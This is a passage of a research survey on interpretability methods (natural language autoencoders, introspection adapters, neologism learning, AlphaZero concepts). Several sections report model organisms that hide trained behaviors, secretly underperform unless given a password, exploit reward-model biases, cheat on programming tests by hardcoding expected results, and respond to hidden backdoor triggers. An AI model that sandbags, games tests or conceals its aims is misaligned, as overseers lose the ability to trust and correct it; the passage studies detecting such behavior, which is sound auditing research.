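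In all five runs of standard training, private codes developed, meaning false wording that the reconstruction depends on. For example, the verbalizer might always write "lamp" when the story contains a mirror. A reconstructor trained with it learns to read "lamp" as "mirror", and the score is as good as if the word were right. Where codes appeared, the share of claims that the reconstruction depended on was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share that were true. When Dingeto substituted a separately trained reconstructor, the dependence on coded wording fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims still helped the reconstruction.

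Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had tested their own NLAs for hidden codes by changing the wording of descriptions. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly, and this reduction did not grow during training. Condensing a description to two or three sentences reduced the FVE much more, but condensing also removes information. Denamganaï similarly found that a paraphrase by an outside model typically moved the reconstruction only 2.1% of the way towards the description of another conversation. Shuffling the words moved it 15.2%, so word order carries some information, as it does in ordinary English.

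This is good evidence against a code hidden in the choice of words. It is weaker evidence against codes like those in Dingeto's experiments, because a French translation of "lamp" still refers to a lamp. But with a code of that kind, the reconstruction would have to depend on particular false details, and in the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, it depended noticeably on very few details of any kind. The main problem there seems to be that a description can score highly just by conveying the general subject.

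### Proposed repairs

Dingeto's solution is to train the model under study instead of its interpreter. The method, RECAP, attaches small linear classifiers to the model during its training and rewards it for keeping chosen content readable in its activations. In the artificial settings, new NLAs then described this content correctly almost every time, and no codes appeared. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, 44% of the words the verbalizer claimed were in the text were actually there, compared with 6% without RECAP. A separate probe was more reliable, giving a true claim a higher score than a false one about 96% of the time, up from 82%. Dingeto therefore recommends using the probe to check the verbalizer's claims.

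Developers have to build RECAP into a model's training and choose in advance what should stay readable. RECAP could therefore help them monitor known subjects, but not discover anything unexpected that the model has learned. Content can also be readable without affecting what the model does. In Dingeto's tests, altering the readable content barely changed the model's behavior.

Lek and colleagues keep the original model fixed and change the reward. They point out that a description usually fits many possible activations, and that the ordinary reconstructor has to give a single answer. If μ is the average of the activations that fit, the lowest expected loss it can achieve is

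2 − 2|μ|

so a description earns nothing for information that leaves the average unchanged. Suppose an activation can point up, down, left or right, all equally likely. Learning that it is horizontal rules out half the options, but the average of left and right is zero, just like the average of all four. The reconstructor can do no better than before.

Their method, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and has it remove the noise. If the noisy copy could have come from either "up" or "right", the word "horizontal" now identifies the source as "right" and is rewarded. On three open models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth of unsupported claims and producing fewer writing defects. It still doesn't require claims to be true, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it may reward unsupported wording.

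In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) followed ordinary training on Qwen3-8B with a short final phase in which another language model, acting as a judge, rewarded true claims about the text and penalized false ones. This substantially improved accuracy and did little harm to most other abilities. When they used this reward throughout training, the verbalizer became vague. It wrote of an "academic event or presentation announcement", while the ordinary verbalizer had named specific universities, including wrong ones. The judge could check claims about the text and its likely continuations but not about the model's reasoning, so it is unclear whether claims about the reasoning also became more accurate.

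They also gave the verbalizer activations from many layers and a summary of earlier positions, which helped on several tests. After the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, the reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing how the model had solved a math problem and when a book was written. Further training therefore rewarded information that was less useful to people.

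Denamganaï suggests adding a reward for ranking true descriptions above false ones. That would target the failure directly, but it requires descriptions already known to be true. Šekrst and Geld propose a check that doesn't. Researchers would edit the part of a description that says what an activation does, and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support that part, and they should mark it as unverified. If it does, they can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activations, as in the rhyme experiment, and see whether the model behaves as the description predicts.

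### Active knowledge and stored knowledge

Despite these faults, an NLA can sometimes recover knowledge that a model fails to report when asked. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess the age of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, or the native language of someone writing in English. They phrased the questions in 32 ways, and for almost every phrasing, Qwen did better when it read the verbalizer's descriptions of its activations than when it read the text. Tracking such traits helps a model predict the next word, but it may never have learned to name them during its training as an assistant. The verbalizer may also have learned to notice traits that Qwen would overlook, because its warm start used summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model.

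The advantage may not extend to stronger models. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same traits much more accurately from the text alone. NLAs also seem less useful for predicting what a model would do in other circumstances. Bazzani and Mossing cite later experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, in which NLAs and several similar tools were no more helpful than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would alter the model's behavior.

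Each description covers one activation, at one layer and one position in a text. An activation holds what the model is currently representing, which is a tiny part of what its weights store. If the model is writing about spiders, a perfect description of its activations would include the information about spiders it was using, but not the capital of Texas. The description also would not explain how the weights produced the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that their method does not reveal the algorithms a model implements. If a model assumes that doctors are male, an NLA might show that it is representing a particular doctor as a man, but a person would still have to compare many such cases to find the general assumption.

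To find out what a model has learned, researchers therefore have to find a prompt that makes the knowledge active, then read the right layer at the right position. In the audit, questions as general as "What is your hidden goal?" sometimes brought up the invented study, but that model had learned dozens of behaviors connected to it. A fact from a single obscure document might not become active until a prompt mentioned its subject. Running an NLA on every token a model reads and writes becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens, because each activation takes about 500 tokens to describe. Introspection adapters avoid this search by training a model to report directly what fine-tuning changed.

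## Training models to report what fine-tuning changed

Nobody knows for certain the correct description of an activation, so researchers can test descriptions only indirectly. They can better test descriptions of a change in a model's weights, because they can make the change themselves. If they fine-tune a model to bring up tidal pools in every conversation and then ask what is unusual about its behavior, they know the right answer before the model replies. They can also make hundreds of such changes and use the known answers to train models to report more accurately.

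### Preferences chosen at random

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models could report preferences in numbers. They used 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth was always shopping for a condo, for example, and Thor for a refrigerator. The two options on offer always differed in the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each attribute, the researchers drew a random importance between −100 and 100, and the character chose the option with the higher score:

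score = sum over the five attributes of (importance × value)

They fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without ever showing the models the importances. The researchers then had the models make new choices and used these to estimate the importances the models had learned. The learned importances were close to the intended ones, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87.

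In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The models stated no choices in these conversations, so they could not infer the weightings from them. The reported weightings correlated with the learned ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Common sense could not explain these correlations, since Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. For the original models, which had not been trained on the characters' choices, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01.

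Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report more accurately. They fine-tuned them on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated the process. They also tested the models on 100 new characters whose choices had not been used in any fine-tuning. For example, a model choosing which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer had to rely on its existing assumptions about him.

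| Correlation between reported and actual importance | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Random preferences, before training in reporting | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Random preferences, after training | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Preferences the models already had, before training | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Preferences the models already had, after training | 0.71 | 0.70 |

For comparison, the best correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people reporting their own preferences is about 0.80.

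The last two rows matter most for explaining what a model has learned, because they concern preferences that fine-tuning did not add. But their results are also easier to explain without assuming that the model observes how it chooses. A model that associates Valjean with poverty might choose the cheaper cereal and report that price matters to him, both because of that association. Or the training might just have taught the models to use the scale from −100 to 100 more sensibly. Researchers could test these explanations by checking whether a different model, trained in the same way, predicts the same importances equally well.

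The models may have learned to give reports that match their behavior at the same time as they learned the behavior, so Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models introspect. The same may be true of the models in *Tell Me About Yourself* that described themselves as risk-seeking.

### Describing a change in the weights

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) sets a more general task than reporting five numbers. The task is to answer questions about how a fine-tuned copy of a model differs from the original. Unknown differences are hard to find, but researchers can easily create models with known differences, so they can make as many test cases as they need. Every copy receives the same question, so neither the question's text nor general knowledge can reveal how a particular copy differs from the others. This rules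 out one source of false success in work on activations.

Researchers fine-tuned 4,760 copies of a model, each to bring up a different topic, but only if the user's message began with a secret code. For example, one copy talked about basketball after "Your SEP code is 432". The researchers then trained a single LoRA adapter that, when attached to any of the copies, should make it name its topic when asked. On 100 copies that were not used to train the adapter, Qwen3-4B's answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the right topic, compared with 1.21 without the adapter.

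The question didn't contain the secret code, so the trained models could report a triggered behavior without seeing its trigger. But they still had trouble reporting the trigger itself, as did the model that Wang and colleagues tested. When Goel and colleagues trained adapters to name the three-digit code, the adapters failed on all 100 test copies of each of five models. The researchers tentatively suggest that a model can recognize a code without being able to produce it. Similarly, a computer that stores only a scrambled version of a password can check the password but not display it.

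In a second task, each copy learned about one invented event, such as a dragon boat race in Vancouver, from 100 news stories that never included the headline. An adapter trained to supply the headlines scored 4.22 on new copies of Qwen3-4B. But the topic adapter scored only 1.25 on the news copies, and the news adapter only 1.22 on the topic copies, hardly better than no adapter. Each adapter had learned to give only one kind of report, which Goel and colleagues attribute to the narrow training data.

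### Introspection adapters

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, used larger models and far more varied behaviors. They made 682 fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.3 70B in eight categories. Some copies always recommended the cheapest home, some added errors when asked to fix spelling, some played down fire risks, and some answered questions on a subject correctly only when given a password. For most categories, they instructed the original model to act out a behavior, then fine-tuned a copy on its replies without the instructions. They removed or rewrote replies that described the behavior, so that the copies would not learn the description along with the behavior.

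They then trained one introspection adapter for all the copies together. If M is the original model, Δᵢ the change that gives copy i its behavior, A the introspection adapter, x a question and y the correct description, training reduces

loss(A) = − average of log P(y | x) for the model M + Δᵢ + A

Only A changes during this training. A can lower the loss somewhat by learning what the descriptions usually look like, but lowering it further requires making the answer depend on Δᵢ.

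An adapter trained this way still invents behaviors, so the researchers added a stage of direct preference optimization. They collected the adapter's answers about copies trained to have the 10% of behaviors they had held back, and another model scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy. The researchers paired answers that scored at least 7 with answers that scored at least two points lower, and trained the adapter to favor the higher-scoring one. They also paired correct descriptions with descriptions of unrelated behaviors. This stage rewards accuracy directly, which is possible only because the researchers know what each copy has learned.

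The main test of the introspection adapter was AuditBench, a set of 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as subtly promoting Russia's interests, and have been trained not to admit to it. An automated investigator questions each model with the help of an auditing tool, then makes ten guesses about the hidden behavior and succeeds if any is right. It succeeded 59% of the time with the introspection adapter, 53% with the next best tool and 44% with the best earlier tool that reads a model's internals.

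When the researchers directly questioned the models with the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 described their hidden behavior correctly at least once. That is a generous standard, because someone who didn't know the answer would have to tell the correct description from the wrong ones.

Larger models gained more from training the adapter. On new behaviors from the training categories, accuracy rose from 37.7% for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% for one with 14 billion. Without the adapter, accuracy stayed below 10% at every size. In a separate experiment on the 14-billion-weight model, training on seven categories instead of one raised accuracy on familiar kinds of behavior from 20.5% to 64.4%. Accuracy was much lower on the unfamiliar kinds in AuditBench, where it rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five and then stopped improving.

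The adapter may mostly help a model express information that is already in its activations. Adding one trained vector to a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions, and a minimal LoRA adapter in one layer did 69% as well as the full adapter. The researchers also applied the logit lens to a copy trained to attach safety warnings to every sentence. Without the introspection adapter, words related to the warnings appeared in the middle layers but faded before the output. With the adapter, these words lasted to the final layer. Similarly, models' outputs denied an injected concept that was detectable in their middle layers. Shenoy and colleagues do not claim that their models introspect in the sense of having access that an outsider lacks.

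### Behaviors without the aim behind them

Natural language autoencoders helped auditors discover that a model organism knew it was exploiting the biases of reward models, but did not help them find more of the ways it did this. Introspection adapters did reveal more of these behaviors in a version of the same organism built from Llama. Across 100 questions, the model reported 16 of its 52 behaviors with the adapter and 2 without it. Training had not directly taught one of the 16. But the model never said that its underlying aim was to score well with reward models.

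This is probably because each training answer describes a single behavior, such as adding errors when asked to fix spelling, so the adapter had no practice in describing what many behaviors have in common. Learning the aim would be more useful, though, because someone who knew it could have predicted many of the 36 behaviors the model did not report. The aim is not obvious from a list of 16 habits that includes putting chocolate in recipes.

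The adapter's reports also resembled its training answers in other tests. The UK AI Security Institute had trained two models to underperform secretly, and ten earlier detection methods had failed to identify them reliably. With an introspection adapter, 33.0% of the models' replies described some kind of deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% for similar models without that behavior. But those replies typically described answering certain questions wrongly unless given a password, which was the behavior of copies in the adapter's training set, not of these two models. Shenoy and colleagues could not rule out that the adapter was responding to some unrelated similarity between the two models and those copies.

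Detailed rules are harder to recover than a single habit. In *From LoRA to Language*, Dintakurthy Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct skill documents, which are written instructions for tasks such as reviewing code. They fine-tuned LoRA adapters on 41 such documents in two ways, then attached another adapter trained to make the model write out the document. When fine-tuning had taught the model to recite a document, this method recovered 80–93% of the instructions in the document's prose. When fine-tuning had used only answers that followed the document, it recovered 1–2%, even though the model had learned enough of the skill to gain about half the benefit of having the document in its prompt.

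The comparison favors recitation because the writing adapter had learned from cases in which the weights stored the text. But a writing adapter trained on 45 adapters that had learned purely from examples still recovered only about 7%. A rule learned this way may therefore be very hard to recover in words, even when the model follows it.

For adapters of this second kind, Dintakurthy Swadha and colleagues had more success with an outside observer. They had an agent built on Claude run the original and fine-tuned models on the same text-based household game and describe how they differed. Some of the fine-tuned models had an arbitrary habit, such as checking their inventory just before the winning move. The agent described the right habit in 10 of 12 sessions and never described a wrong one. In such cases, comparing the two models' behavior can replace asking the fine-tuned model what changed,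 as long as the original is available and the observer happens to try situations that bring out the difference.

### Changes that nobody planned

Developers also need to know about changes they did not intend. A company might fine-tune a model on ordinary customer-support conversations, for example, and find that it now refuses fewer dangerous requests. No one wrote down a description of that change in advance. In August 2026, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, obtained descriptions by measuring such changes. They downloaded 213 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B from the public site Hugging Face and gave them 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories. Another model scored each reply from 1 to 5 for how far it complied. If e(model, c) is a model's average score in category c,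 the change is

shift in c = e(fine-tuned model, c) − e(original model, c)

A positive shift means the model has become riskier. The researchers trained introspection adapters to report these shifts in nine of the categories, then tested the adapters on other categories and on models not used in training.

They also proposed a new design, the delta-aware adapter. A standard introspection adapter receives the same input as the layer it is attached to. The delta-aware adapter receives two separate inputs, the output of the layer's original weights and the amount that fine-tuning adds to it, so it can use the difference directly. The table shows how often each method correctly said whether Qwen3-14B had become safer, riskier or neither.

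| Test | Always giving the most common answer | Probe on activations | Standard adapter | Delta-aware adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models, familiar categories | 64.6% | 66.4% | 71.6% | 72.6% |
| Familiar models, new categories | 43.7% | 64.8% | 62.1% | 66.9% |
| New models, new categories | 48.4% | 45.0% | 47.0% | 56.3% |

The last row is closest to real use, and the results there are weak. On Gemma, the delta-aware adapter scored 51.9%, barely better than the 51.0% it would have scored by always giving the most common answer. The probe did about as well as the adapters in several tests, so the adapters' accuracy at choosing among three answers is not a good reason to prefer self-reports to a probe. But unlike a probe, an adapter can write a report of a few hundred words on how the model's replies have changed. In all six combinations of model family and test, these reports matched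 the measured changes much better than what the models wrote without an adapter. Yoshida and colleagues see such reports as a first check that needs few resources, to be done before a full safety evaluation.

### Knowledge from pretraining

Even an unplanned change is a difference from a known starting model, so Shenoy and colleagues tested behavior that the starting model already had. They took two AuditBench models, one that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and one that cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the tests' expected results into its code. They used each as a starting model, fine-tuned copies of it to have other behaviors, and trained an introspection adapter on those copies. Every copy still had the older behavior, but none of the answers used to train the adapter mentioned it.

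With this adapter attached, the starting model reported the older behavior in 8–10% of its answers. The rate was 22–26% when the researchers instead added the same behaviors after training an adapter. Without an adapter, the models never reported these behaviors. These figures are rough because they come from two behaviors and from adapters that had not gone through the preference stage.

The loss function gives a reason to expect a gap. The older behavior is the same in every copy, while the correct answer differs from copy to copy, so the older behavior doesn't help predict the answer and mentioning it would raise the loss. Training therefore pushes the adapter to report only what is different about each copy. The adapter still reported the older behavior sometimes, which is encouraging because it suggests that the adapter had learned something more general than detecting differences.

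But researchers had added both of these behaviors to Llama by fine-tuning, so the unaltered Llama shows what the model would be like without them. No such comparison exists for what Llama learned in pretraining, its original training on text. A model learns the capital of Texas, the grammar of English and the assumption that doctors are male in a single long process that starts from random weights. The difference between the random weights and the trained model is everything the model has learned, so asking what changed would not single out any one of these things.

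The researchers also have no list of right answers to check a pretrained model's reports against, because nobody decided in advance what pretraining would teach. When Shenoy and colleagues attached an introspection adapter to the original Llama, many of the behaviors it reported were those of the fine-tuned copies, not Llama's own. A true report about Llama could have been among them, but the researchers could not have identified it from its wording.

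Goel and colleagues suggest that a more broadly trained adapter might let a base model report which of its behaviors would most concern its creators. The report might depend heavily on the adapter's training set. When Shenoy and colleagues included copies with harmless, helpful behaviors in the training set, the average rate at which AuditBench models reported misaligned behavior fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. The choice of training set could also make a base model seem more or less worrying than it is, and researchers would have no known answer to check its report against.

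Measuring models' behavior offers a partial solution. Plunkett and colleagues did not train their models to hold particular assumptions about Jean Valjean, but they could estimate from the models' choices how much each attribute mattered. Researchers could train a model to report many behaviors measured this way, then test its reports against measurements of other behaviors, whether those came from fine-tuning or pretraining. However, someone has to think of each behavior and find a way to measure it, so reports on unmeasured behaviors would have to rely on generalization.

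A language model can also read a network's weights without an original to compare them with, at least on a tiny scale. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model on about 4,400 networks of about 2,000 weights each. The model answered set questions about a network from its full weights, such as whether it had dead neurons. None of the training networks had a hidden trigger, but the answers still helped to tell networks with triggers from clean ones. Detection using these answers scored 0.93 for the simplest kind of trigger and 0.81 across four kinds, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

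These questions concern irregularities in the weights rather than what a network knows. A general-purpose model without this training did not do well at explaining what weights mean. According to *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), the names such a model gave to a network's categories came largely from its own knowledge of public datasets. Kabra and colleagues could train their reader because they could make thousands of networks from scratch and knew what was wrong with each. To do the same for knowledge from pretraining, researchers would have to pretrain many language models that differed in known ways, and a single pretraining run is already the most expensive step in building a language model.

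## Learned concepts that have no existing word

Activation verbalizers and introspection adapters produce English text, so they can describe only what English can express. But a model may have concepts that match no English word. In 2016, the program AlphaGo surprised commentators with move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol, a top Go player. It may have played the move because of a general pattern in the position that people still have no name for.

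*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that people and machines sort the world differently, even where they seem to share a concept. What a model treats as high-quality code, for example, probably differs from what a programmer means by the phrase. The paper therefore treats interpretability as a communication problem and proposes new words (neologisms), both for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that machines need to learn.

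### How much a new word should leave out

Anyone with a copy of a network can list every calculation it performs, but the list is too detailed to explain the network. At the other extreme, the statement that AlphaZero will give up pieces for a better position is too general to predict its moves. Hewitt and colleagues point out that ordinary vocabulary avoids both extremes. English has no word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one person's table, because people would hardly ever use it. It has very few words as general as "thing", because they convey so little. Most words that stay in use, such as "doomscroll", fall somewhere in between.

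A new word can also keep researchers from assuming that a model's concept matches the human one. OpenAI found a neuron whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and his co-authors would mark the word to show that it refers to the machine's version of sentiment, which probably differs from the human one in ways nobody has worked out. The same precaution might have helped with the "sycophancy" feature, whose label Chalmers questioned.

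One objection is that people don't need new words because they can describe an unfamiliar concept by combining familiar ones. The position paper concedes that this may always be possible, but warns that the description could be long and cumbersome. If English had no word for "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and they could not form words like "houseboat" and "courthouse". The paper also acknowledges that naming a concept is different from understanding it, so someone still has to explain what the new word means.

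### Training a word and asking what it means

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested whether a model could provide that explanation. They used Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, and proceeded as follows:

1. Add a new word to the model's vocabulary. Its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it when it enters the model, starts as a copy of an unrelated word's embedding.
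2. Collect answers that share a property, such as being one sentence long. Pair each with a question that ends "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the blank.
3. Adjust the new embedding, and nothing else, to make those answers more probable.
4. Ask the model what the new word means.
5. Replace the new word with the model's description in other questions, and check whether the answers change in the same way.

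The researchers call the fourth step self-verbalization and the fifth plug-in evaluation. In the simplest version, if e is the new embedding, x a question and y an answer with the desired property, training reduces

loss(e) = − average of log P(y | x, e)

The researchers got better results by also training against the model's ordinary answers. The rest of the model stays frozen, so it behaves as before whenever the new word is absent from the prompt. This makes its self-reports easier to interpret than those of a fine-tuned model, because training could not have changed how the model describes things in general.

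### "Give me a lack answer"

In an early, informal experiment, the researchers trained a word on terse, single-sentence answers and asked Gemma for synonyms. Its suggestions included "lack". The researchers had hoped for something like "short" or "concise" and at first saw this as a failure, according to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the work.

They tried it anyway, asking Gemma for a tiramisu recipe and adding "Give me a lack answer". Gemma's recipe was "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." Across their test questions, its average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also shortened the median answer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, from 37 sentences to 4.

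Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that affects models much as the new word does, though to people the two seem unrelated. The blog post reports that "lack" captured the clipped tone of the training answers better than an explicit request for a single sentence. A person told only that the new word meant "lack" would be unlikely to guess that it called for short answers, though someone who knows the result can find a connection, since a terse answer lacks detail.

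### What the plug-in test measures

The researchers then trained separate words for seven properties, using 2,100 examples for each, and scored every description by how much of the intended change it produced:

score = (result with the description − ordinary result) / (training answers' result − ordinary result)

Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the single-sentence training answers averaged 1.2, so "lack" would score about 65%. The table gives the scores for the new words and for two kinds of description.

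| Property of the training answers | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing to answer | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions did almost as well as the new words on average, but Gemini helped write them. Gemma answered twelve questions about each new word, such as what characterizes the kind of answer it refers to, and Gemini turned the replies into a single instruction. Gemini could therefore have used patterns in the replies that Gemma never described. The researchers suspect this happened with "like", which Gemma may have used unusually often in its replies.

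Some of the synonyms seem to describe the word an embedding started as rather than the meaning it learned. The new word for short answers started as a copy of "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The new word for frequent use of "like" started as "single", and its synonyms included "solitary", "lone" and "isolated", even though it made Gemma use "like" as often as the training answers did. The starting point can't be the whole explanation, because the new word for long answers also started as "accurate", but its synonyms included "lengthy" and "voluminous".

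The plug-in test measures whether a description has the right effect on a model, not whether it would inform a person. "Detailed" is a reasonable synonym for a word that produces long answers, but it scored −6%, meaning it made Gemma's answers slightly shorter. Conversely, the description of the word for wrong answers scored 127%, but it told the model to reply with a random word or string of characters, or to refuse. Such replies are wrong, but someone reading the description might not realize that the training answers were simply incorrect.

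All seven properties also have ordinary English names, which the researchers used to generate the training answers. Two other experiments came closer to a concept without a name. In the position paper, the researchers trained a new word on the answers Gemma had scored highest, to capture Gemma's own standard of quality. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" this, Gemma refused, saying it could not provide unsafe recipes. Gemma did often give refusals its lowest scores, so the experiment had revealed something about its standard. But the scores differed only modestly, averaging 3.8 out of 5 for "extremely good" answers and 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones.

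In the other experiment, the researchers trained a word for answers that a stronger Gemini model would rate as more probable than a reference answer. English has no word for this property, and a reader would have trouble recognizing it. With the new word in the prompt, 67% of Gemma's answers had the property, compared with 28% with five examples instead, so the word taught Gemma the concept better than the examples did. The experiment measured only the effect on Gemma's answers, not whether Gemma could explain the concept. The blog post says that nobody yet knows when self-verbalization works, and that it may work less well for tasks that depend less on particular words.

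### Teaching grandmasters without words

People can also learn an unnamed concept from examples. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and cannot write, so the researchers behind *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* had to extract its concepts from its activations. When AlphaZero chooses a move, it searches through possible continuations and prefers some to others. The researchers assumed that a concept explained each preference and looked for a direction in activation space that could represent it. If z⁺ is an activation from the preferred continuation and z⁻ one from a rejected continuation at the same depth, they looked for a vector v with

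v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every depth

while keeping the sum of the absolute values of v's entries as small as possible, so that v contained little irrelevant information. They used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. These were likely to involve ideas that it had learned late in training.

This gave them many candidates, but some would be familiar to any chess player and others applied to only one position. To find the useful ones, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely picked the right move in positions where a concept mattered, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained another copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.

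They then checked the remaining concepts for novelty. They compared how accurately they could rebuild each vector from AlphaZero's activations on its own games and from its activations on human games:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

A concept passed if this was consistently positive, which removed another 27.1%. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both tests.

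Four leading grandmasters then tried to learn some of these concepts without any explanation in words. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then saw AlphaZero's preferred moves and continuations for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
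| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In total, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's moves and 24 of 52 afterwards. These numbers are small, and the fourth grandmaster improved by only one puzzle. The study also had no comparison group that practiced on unrelated positions, so the second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may have become better at guessing AlphaZero's moves. The test with the student network is stronger evidence that the positions taught something specific.

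In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward to provoke a pawn advance, then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn advance weakened the opposing king's protection, which made a later queen sacrifice possible. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept at first and two of four afterwards. The researchers describe the concept as improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's, and they acknowledge that human players also provoke pawn advances. The way AlphaZero combined such ideas seemed new, but a short description leaves most of that out.

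The lessons did not teach every concept successfully. For example, one concept involved favoring control of space over winning back lost material. A grandmaster found the right move in one of its puzzles before the lesson but rejected AlphaZero's move in a later puzzle. The researchers think this concept may need more examples because human players learn to prioritize other considerations.

### Sending a concept from one model to another

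Language models, unlike AlphaZero, can put a concept into words for each other. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, measured how much of a concept survives the process. They took 1,270 criteria that people might use to judge jokes, stories, news pages, scientific papers and other kinds of text. For each criterion, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise, the test worked like this:

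1. A sender model receives a prompt describing the criterion and labels a set of texts "yes" or "no".
2. A receiver model sees the texts and labels, but not the prompt, and writes a prompt that could have produced the labels.
3. The sender labels new texts twice, once with each prompt. The more information one set of labels gives about the other, the more of the concept the receiver has recovered.

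Before running the test, the researchers searched for the best wording of each sender's prompt, so that poor wording would not look like a limit of language. They used 14 open models with 1.2 to 73 billion weights and gave each a capability score, z. For each criterion, they fitted a straight line and an S-shaped curve to the results:

recovery = a + bz  or  recovery = L / (1 + exp(−k(z − z₀)))

Here L is the ceiling that the curve approaches as models improve. The researchers compared it with how well the best models transmitted simple rules, such as whether a text contains a question mark. They sorted the criteria into three classes:

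| Class | Number of criteria | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the level of simple rules | 321 | Patterns in one part of a text, such as a setup and punchline |
| Still rising with capability | 884 | Patterns across a whole text, such as a consistent fictional world |
| Levels off too low | 65 | Often identity or social groups, such as a comic's voice or a community's in-jokes |

Spangher and colleagues conclude that future models might be able to transmit the rising criteria. That is possible, but they fitted a straight line, which cannot show whether transmission levels off beyond the range they tested. The evidence for the third class is stronger. All 65 criteria stayed below the level of the simple rules even with GPT-5.6, which was far more capable than any of the 14 models. Showing the receiver 90 labeled texts instead of 30 made no difference either.

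The link to identity and social groups is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. It was the most distinctive feature of the third class but applied to only 23% of that class's criteria. Another 15% depended on something else outside the text.

Some of these criteria are easier for people. The researchers found earlier studies of human agreement for 37 of the 65, and people agreed moderately or strongly on 28 of those 37 (76%). For instance, trained annotators largely agreed about whom a darkly humorous meme was mocking. They found no studies for the remaining 28 criteria, so the 76% doesn't describe the whole class. Among criteria that models could transmit or were getting better at transmitting, people agreed poorly on 53% of the 679 with earlier studies, including how much a joke makes people laugh.

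This comparison suggests that the limits depend on who is communicating, but the two kinds of study measured different things. The human annotators had to apply a label consistently, often after training and sometimes to images or television scenes. The receiving model had to work out a rule from labeled texts, and it could succeed with the wrong one. If a sender labeled all the long jokes and no others as surprising, a receiver that looked only at length would reproduce the labels perfectly.

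### Showing as well as telling

Spangher and colleagues expected examples to help where descriptions failed, as examples seem to have helped the grandmasters. The team added four labeled texts to the sender's prompt for each of 449 criteria. Recovery rose by only 0.006 bits on average with the two models that benefited most. Repeating the test with the same prompt typically changed the result by several times that amount. Only four criteria improved clearly in both models, about as many as chance would produce.

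In the main test, the receiver has to write a rule, which could lose anything that only an example can convey. The researchers therefore let the receiver pass on examples instead, but this didn't help either.

The results probably differed from those of AlphaZero's student network because the student's weights changed during its lessons, whereas the language models only saw examples in a prompt. Fine-tuning also worked better than prompting in Treutlein and colleagues' test with codenamed cities. A language model might therefore be able to learn the 65 criteria through further training, even though examples in a prompt weren't enough, but it might still be unable to explain them.

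### Too long to write down, or impossible?

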